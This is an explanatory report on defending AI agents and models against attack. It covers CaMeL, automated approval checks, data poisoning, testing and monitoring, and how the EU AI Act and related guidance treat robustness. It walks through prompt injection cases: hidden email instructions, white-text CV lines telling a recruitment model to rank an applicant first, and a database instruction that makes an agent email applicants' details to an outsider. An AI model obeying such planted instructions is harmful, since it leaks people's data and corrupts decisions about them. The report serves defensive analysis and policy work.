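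Anthropic sells the product and wanted to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than on their own projects. Still, the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. Using both safeguards would have blocked 89.6%, only slightly more than the automated check alone, since people stopped only six commands that it had missed.

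The automated check is itself a learned model, and it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, though nobody had designed them to fool it. In a test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the check switched on. But the average success rate without the check was only 0.09%, so this test provides very little evidence of how much it helped. Willison doubts that the check could stop an attack hidden in a software package that looks like an ordinary part of the job.

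Nobody has measured the cost of human approval in completed tasks very well. Anthropic says that business customers who use the automated check submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't, but the customers chose for themselves whether to use it. The most sensible use of a person's attention is a small number of important decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the programming agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual actions, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. (They may also have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.)

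### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models and a program that supervises them. Suppose Maya asks her assistant to find the date of her dental appointment in her email and add it to her calendar.

1. A privileged model sees only her request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program: search for the dentist's email, extract the date, create a calendar entry.
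2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can apply rules, such as a ban on emailing anything from Maya's private files to a stranger.

A hidden instruction in the email may result in Maya getting the wrong date, but it can't add a step that sends her files to someone, because the email wasn't in the input of the model that chose the steps.

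This gives much stronger protection than training a model to ignore such instructions, but the agent completes fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the agent discovered halfway through that it needed a step the program didn't include.

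The loss can be far larger with small models. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 40 of 57 AgentDojo tasks without a defence and 23 with CaMeL. CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that add wording to the prompt or filter the text, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

A system can lose CaMeL's protection when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that all used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database could therefore make the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outsider.

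The researchers fixed this with a version that passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They compared the designs on 949 attacked cases per model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Separate channels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
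| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures are attack success rates. On the maintenance tasks, the extra channel lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average. The 0.0% for GPT-5.5 without CaMeL doesn't show that the model is safe, because the attacks came from a fixed benchmark. It also means this test can't show any benefit from CaMeL for that model.

CaMeL still has some gaps. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs. For example, an inflated hotel rating could trigger a booking. The interpreter can also lose track of a value's origin when the value depends only indirectly on untrusted data. Finally, CaMeL suits requests that state what to do, but if Maya asks the agent to carry out whatever her landlord's letter says, the steps have to come from the letter.

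### Checking training data and downloaded models

Anyone who can write to a model's training data is another possible attacker. The factory can record who took and labelled each picture, and check a sample. If 25 of 5,000 pictures have false labels, a random sample of 500 has about a 93% chance of including at least one.

Sampling is much less useful for text from the web. If 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has only a 2.5% chance of including one, and the person checking might not recognise it. Developers who use such text have to rely more on choosing sources that strangers can't easily edit. They can also leave out web pages' comment sections, which would prevent poisoning by the route that Graf and colleagues studied.

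A company that downloads a finished model can confirm that nobody changed the file on the way by comparing its cryptographic fingerprint with the one the publisher lists. It can also insist on a file format that stores only the model's numbers, which keeps out malicious code like that in the files JFrog found. Neither step can detect a learned backdoor, so if the company has reason to distrust the publisher, it should choose another model or give this one very little access.

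The same caution applies to the software around a model. The altered version of Cline was available for about eight hours, so a company that waited a few days before installing new versions would have avoided it. Waiting also delays security fixes, so urgent ones need an exception.

### Testing, monitoring and withdrawal

Tests before release should include adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any filter tested with that model and attack would have looked almost perfect.

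Supporting a claim of very low risk takes many tests. If no attack succeeds in n independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A team that wants to show a rate below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 attempts, all of which fail. Rewordings of the same attack don't count as separate attempts because they aren't independent.

The team should also test the containment separately. It can replace the model with a simple program that deliberately tries to misuse every tool, and see which attempts the surrounding software blocks. This shows how much damage a completely hijacked agent could do, without anyone having to invent a clever prompt. Evtimov and colleagues add that a system's designers should not be the only people who test it.

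Someone has to monitor the system for misbehaviour after release. Infosecurity Europe reports that Ariel Fogel urged security teams to watch agents' behaviour live and install mechanisms to stop them immediately, because an agent can act faster than a person can read. For Maya's assistant, warning signs include a message to an unfamiliar address or a sudden search through hundreds of files. Claude Code has a simple stopping rule. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

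A plan for withdrawing a model should cover who can switch it off, what will do its work in the meantime and how to cancel its credentials. A stolen password can still work after the model is fixed, as the Cline case probably showed. The delivery company DPD turned off its customer-service chatbot in January 2024 after customers got it to swear at them. That was easy because customers could still contact the company in other ways. It would be harder for a business that has dismissed everyone who used to do the model's work.

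Replacing a model can take much longer than switching it off. Evtimov and colleagues saw companies run old and new versions side by side because other software relied on the old version's outputs, so models with known weaknesses stayed in use for long periods. They recommend putting separate checks around the model, since developers can update these quickly without retraining it.

### How the two deployments turn out

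Maya's assistant is useful because it can read both her email and her files, so it is best to restrict its ability to communicate with the outside. The assistant can save drafts, but only Maya can send them. Ordinary software shows her the recipient and any attachments, and warns her if she has never written to that address. The program that displays the assistant's answers doesn't load images from the web. This restriction would have blocked the route EchoLeak used. Maya would have looked over most of these messages anyway, so approving them adds little work.

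A hidden instruction could still make a summary leave out an important deadline. Maya can reduce this risk by having ordinary software list the sender and subject of every unread message beside the summary. She should also not give the agent permission to mark messages as read.

A company that wanted automatic replies would need a tighter restriction. It could let the agent choose only from 16 replies that a person wrote in advance. Each choice can reveal at most 4 bits of information, because 2⁴ = 16. An attacker could in principle extract 4,000 bits, or about 500 characters of text, from 1,000 replies, so the company should also limit the number of replies to each sender.

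The factory has a good reason to put accuracy first. Suppose it checks 100,000 brackets a week and adversarial training would lower the classifier's accuracy by 2 percentage points. At $5 per mistake, the 2,000 extra mistakes a week would cost $520,000 a year. In return, the factory would get protection against someone who alters the camera's pixels by tiny amounts, but anyone with the key to the cabinet could unplug the arm instead.

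The factory still has to test the classifier with dusty lenses, failing lamps and steel from a new supplier. But nobody chooses these conditions to make the classifier fail, so the average error rate on realistic pictures is the right measure. A worker who checks a random sample of brackets by hand each day would notice if the error rate rose, whether the cause was a dirty lens or sabotage.

The answer would change if the factory started buying brackets from an outside supplier and paid only for those that passed. The supplier would then gain from fooling the classifier and would control how each bracket looked. Adversarial training would still be a poor first choice, because a supplier who fills a scratch with polish isn't limited to changing each pixel by 8/255. The factory would do better to inspect more of the accepted brackets by hand and charge the supplier for any bad ones it found.

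## Do laws and standards require more than accuracy?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, without giving accuracy priority. As of December 2026, however, no company has to meet that requirement yet, and neither the Act nor the main technical guidance sets a numerical standard for how well a system must resist attack.

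### What Article 15 covers

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it is used in an area such as education, employment or law enforcement. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) deals with one such use. Suppose a company sells a program that uses a language model to rank job applicants, and an applicant hides a sentence in her CV, in white text, telling the model to rank her first.

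Article 15 of the Act requires the program to be resilient against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, lists what the provider's technical measures have to address "where appropriate":

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which here means tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples
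- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data
- model flaws

Prompt injection is not on the list, but Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read the list as a set of examples in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The hidden sentence in the CV is clearly an attempt to change the program's output. They find "model flaws" harder to interpret because the term has no established meaning in machine learning research.

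They also suggest checking whether a weakness is specific to AI by imagining that fixed rules written by a person replaced the model. If the program ranked applicants by years of experience, the hidden sentence would have no effect, so that weakness is specific to AI. A stolen password would still work, so that weakness is not specific to AI.

The Act uses "robustness" differently from most researchers. Nolte and colleagues interpret robustness in the Act as resistance to accidents, such as faults and unusual inputs, and cybersecurity as resistance to attackers. The robust accuracy that RobustBench measures would therefore count as cybersecurity. By contrast, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets robustness in the article to include resistance to deliberate attempts to get round a system's safeguards.

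Article 15 of the EU AI Act is stricter about accidents than about attacks. Systems have to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers expected less of providers on attacks because providers have less control over strangers than over their own mistakes. The article also requires organisational measures against accidents but mentions only technical ones against attacks. Deciding who can switch a system off is an organisational measure, and it may protect people better than retraining the model. The Act narrows this gap by separately requiring companies that use high-risk systems to take both kinds of measures.

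Accuracy also gets slightly more attention in the rules on measurement. Article 15 requires providers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. It also asks the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but doesn't mention cybersecurity there. However, *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) notes that another article requires the instructions to include information about robustness and cybersecurity, and their limits. Buyers should therefore get some information about a product's security, though perhaps not in a form that lets them compare it with competing products.

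### How secure is "appropriate"?

The provider has to judge what is appropriate from the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and balance security against the Act's other requirements. The remaining risk has to be acceptable but doesn't have to be zero. Nolte and colleagues think this is realistic, since nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to defences.

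Article 15 doesn't settle how robust a system must be or which attacks it must withstand. The most robust network for small photographs gets about 74% of them right under attack, while an ordinary network gets none right. A provider could argue that 74% is the state of the art, that 50% is appropriate because it allows higher accuracy on unaltered photographs, or that the test is irrelevant because a real attacker would use a sticker.

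The choice of measure can also make a weak system look strong. Researchers often measure robustness by how far accuracy drops under attack. If network A falls from 95% to 60% and network B falls from 60% to 50%, B has the smaller drop (10 points against 35), although A is more accurate both with and without an attack. Nolte and colleagues raise the possibility of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks whichever measure makes its system look best.

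The Act applies to whole systems, whereas most researchers test only the model. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers should assess each component separately and then combine the results. Under this approach, software that removes invisible text from a CV before the recruitment program's model reads it could count towards compliance. That is sensible, because such software may stop this trick more reliably than training the model to ignore the text.

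Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, and a provider that follows an approved standard will be presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025, but the standards are late. *Lost in Vagueness* (November 2025) still found major uncertainty about how detailed they would be, and described the Act's robustness provisions as insufficiently specified.

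### What the Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties don't apply yet, partly because the standards are delayed. The EU postponed the duties in July 2026 by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also cites the late appointment of national authorities as a reason. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026.

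Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and new copies of the same model count as old. If the recruitment company first sells its program in November 2027, it can keep selling it to private employers without meeting Article 15. (Providers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

This exemption could discourage improvements. If retraining the model to resist hidden instructions counts as a significant change, a provider that does it must meet all the high-risk duties, which it could have avoided by leaving the weakness alone.

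The Omnibus also narrows what counts as high-risk. A system used only for quality control is no longer a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health or safety, so Article 15 would probably not cover the factory's bracket classifier. It would probably not cover Maya's email assistant either, because managing a private inbox is not a listed use. Most machinery containing AI moves to a separate law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028.

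A provider can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. According to the Omnibus, this applies only to the extent that the provider's declaration under the Act covers what Article 15 requires. This route avoids duplicate paperwork, but a careless assessor could take good passwords and prompt software updates as evidence that the model resists attack.

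### General-purpose models

A separate duty already applies to the largest general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Their providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and the equipment they run on. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Recital 114 of the Act adds that providers should conduct and document adversarial testing, particularly before they first release a model.

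Nolte and colleagues doubt that lawmakers intended "adequate" to set a lower standard than "appropriate", since the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions use a single word for both.

Much of this duty concerns theft and leaks of the model, not how the model responds to hostile inputs. The duty to test is broader, and the Act's explanatory text mentions people who circumvent safety measures, which includes jailbreaks. But the testing is aimed at large-scale risks, so it is less clear whether it covers a prompt injection through which one user loses her savings.

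Until a standard is approved, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code and that Meta had not.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), its AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines. It sent its first requests for information later that month, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's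 first requests for information*. Mondaq reports that one set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people. By comparison, the contest that helped break defences for language models had more than 500 participants. The office will probably have to rely heavily on tests by the companies themselves or outside evaluators.

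### Guidance without legal force

Three technical documents describe attacks on models in more detail than the Act does, but none of them is law.

| Document | Whom it binds | Measurable threshold for resisting attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | None |
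| NIST's taxonomy of attacks (AI 100-2) | Nobody | None |
| ETSI's baseline requirements for AI security | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule adopts them | None |
| NCSC guidance on prompt injection | Nobody | None |

NIST's taxonomy gives attacks standard names and describes known defences and their limits. Its main practical use is to make other documents precise. For example, a buyer can ask for test results on indirect prompt injection instead of asking for a "secure" model, which could mean almost anything.

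ETSI, another European standards body, gives developers and operators thirteen principles that cover a system from design to disposal. One is to design for security as well as functionality and performance, which addresses the habit of putting accuracy first. Another calls for appropriate testing but leaves companies to decide how much is enough. Following ETSI's document doesn't by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for that purpose.

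David C's guidance on prompt injection for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the most useful of the three for someone building an agent. It advises avoiding uses that can't tolerate the remaining risk, which requires a judgement about each system and would be hard to turn into a pass mark.

In the United States, Illinois will require audits from 2028. These will help protect models against attacks only if auditors have to attempt such attacks or examine the results of earlier attempts. An audit that only checked whether a developer had followed its own safety plan would not make up for gaps in the plan.

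### What could an auditor test today?

An auditor could already learn a lot about the recruitment program. She could take 200 real CVs, add a hidden instruction to each and count how many move up the ranking. She could also check whether the software removes invisible text, whether anyone reviews the top candidates, and whether the company keeps records that would reveal an attack. If 30 of the 200 CVs moved up, the program would clearly have a problem. If none did, she would know only that it had resisted that instruction, and an applicant might still find one that works.

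Many proposed checks are less direct. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests that assessors check whether a provider has tested its system under extreme loads, monitors changes in its data and has deliberately introduced faults to see how the system copes. A provider could answer yes to all of these questions and still have a system that fails under attack. In most listed areas the provider also assesses its own system. Outside assessors currently have a role mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition.

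A numerical threshold would prevent some empty paperwork, but a fixed test would be easy to satisfy. If the law had required an attack success rate below 5% on a published list of prompt injections, the defences Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MetaSecAlign could all have passed, even though adaptive attacks beat them almost every time.

An adaptive test measures security much better, but it is hard to base a legal rule on one. Two teams of attackers may get different results on the same system, and a company can't know before the test whether it will pass. Companies reasonably want rules they can check their systems against in advance, but attackers can study those rules too.

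The law's effect on incentives depends on what an auditor will accept. In its assessment of the Act, which Nolte and colleagues quote, the Commission assumed that a business "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works", and that the rules were needed for substandard operators. This is plausible for accuracy, because customers notice errors, but much less plausible for attacks that customers can't see and that harm other people.

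The developer in the earlier example would save only $50,000 a year from a $200,000 defence because others bear most of the loss. If a regulator has a 5% chance each year of catching a company without the defence, a fine of more than $3 million would make the defence worth buying. Fines under the Act can be that large, with a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its transparency rules.

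Now suppose a $20,000 report on a fixed test also satisfies the regulator. The defence costs a net $150,000, so the company will buy the report, and a larger fine won't change its choice.

Regulators could instead specify how hard testers must try to break the system. For example, they could require the provider to give outside testers full details of the defences and two weeks to attack them, and to report every successful attack and how it responded. The provider would then know in advance what the test involves. The results would still depend on the testers' skill, and there may not be enough good testers.
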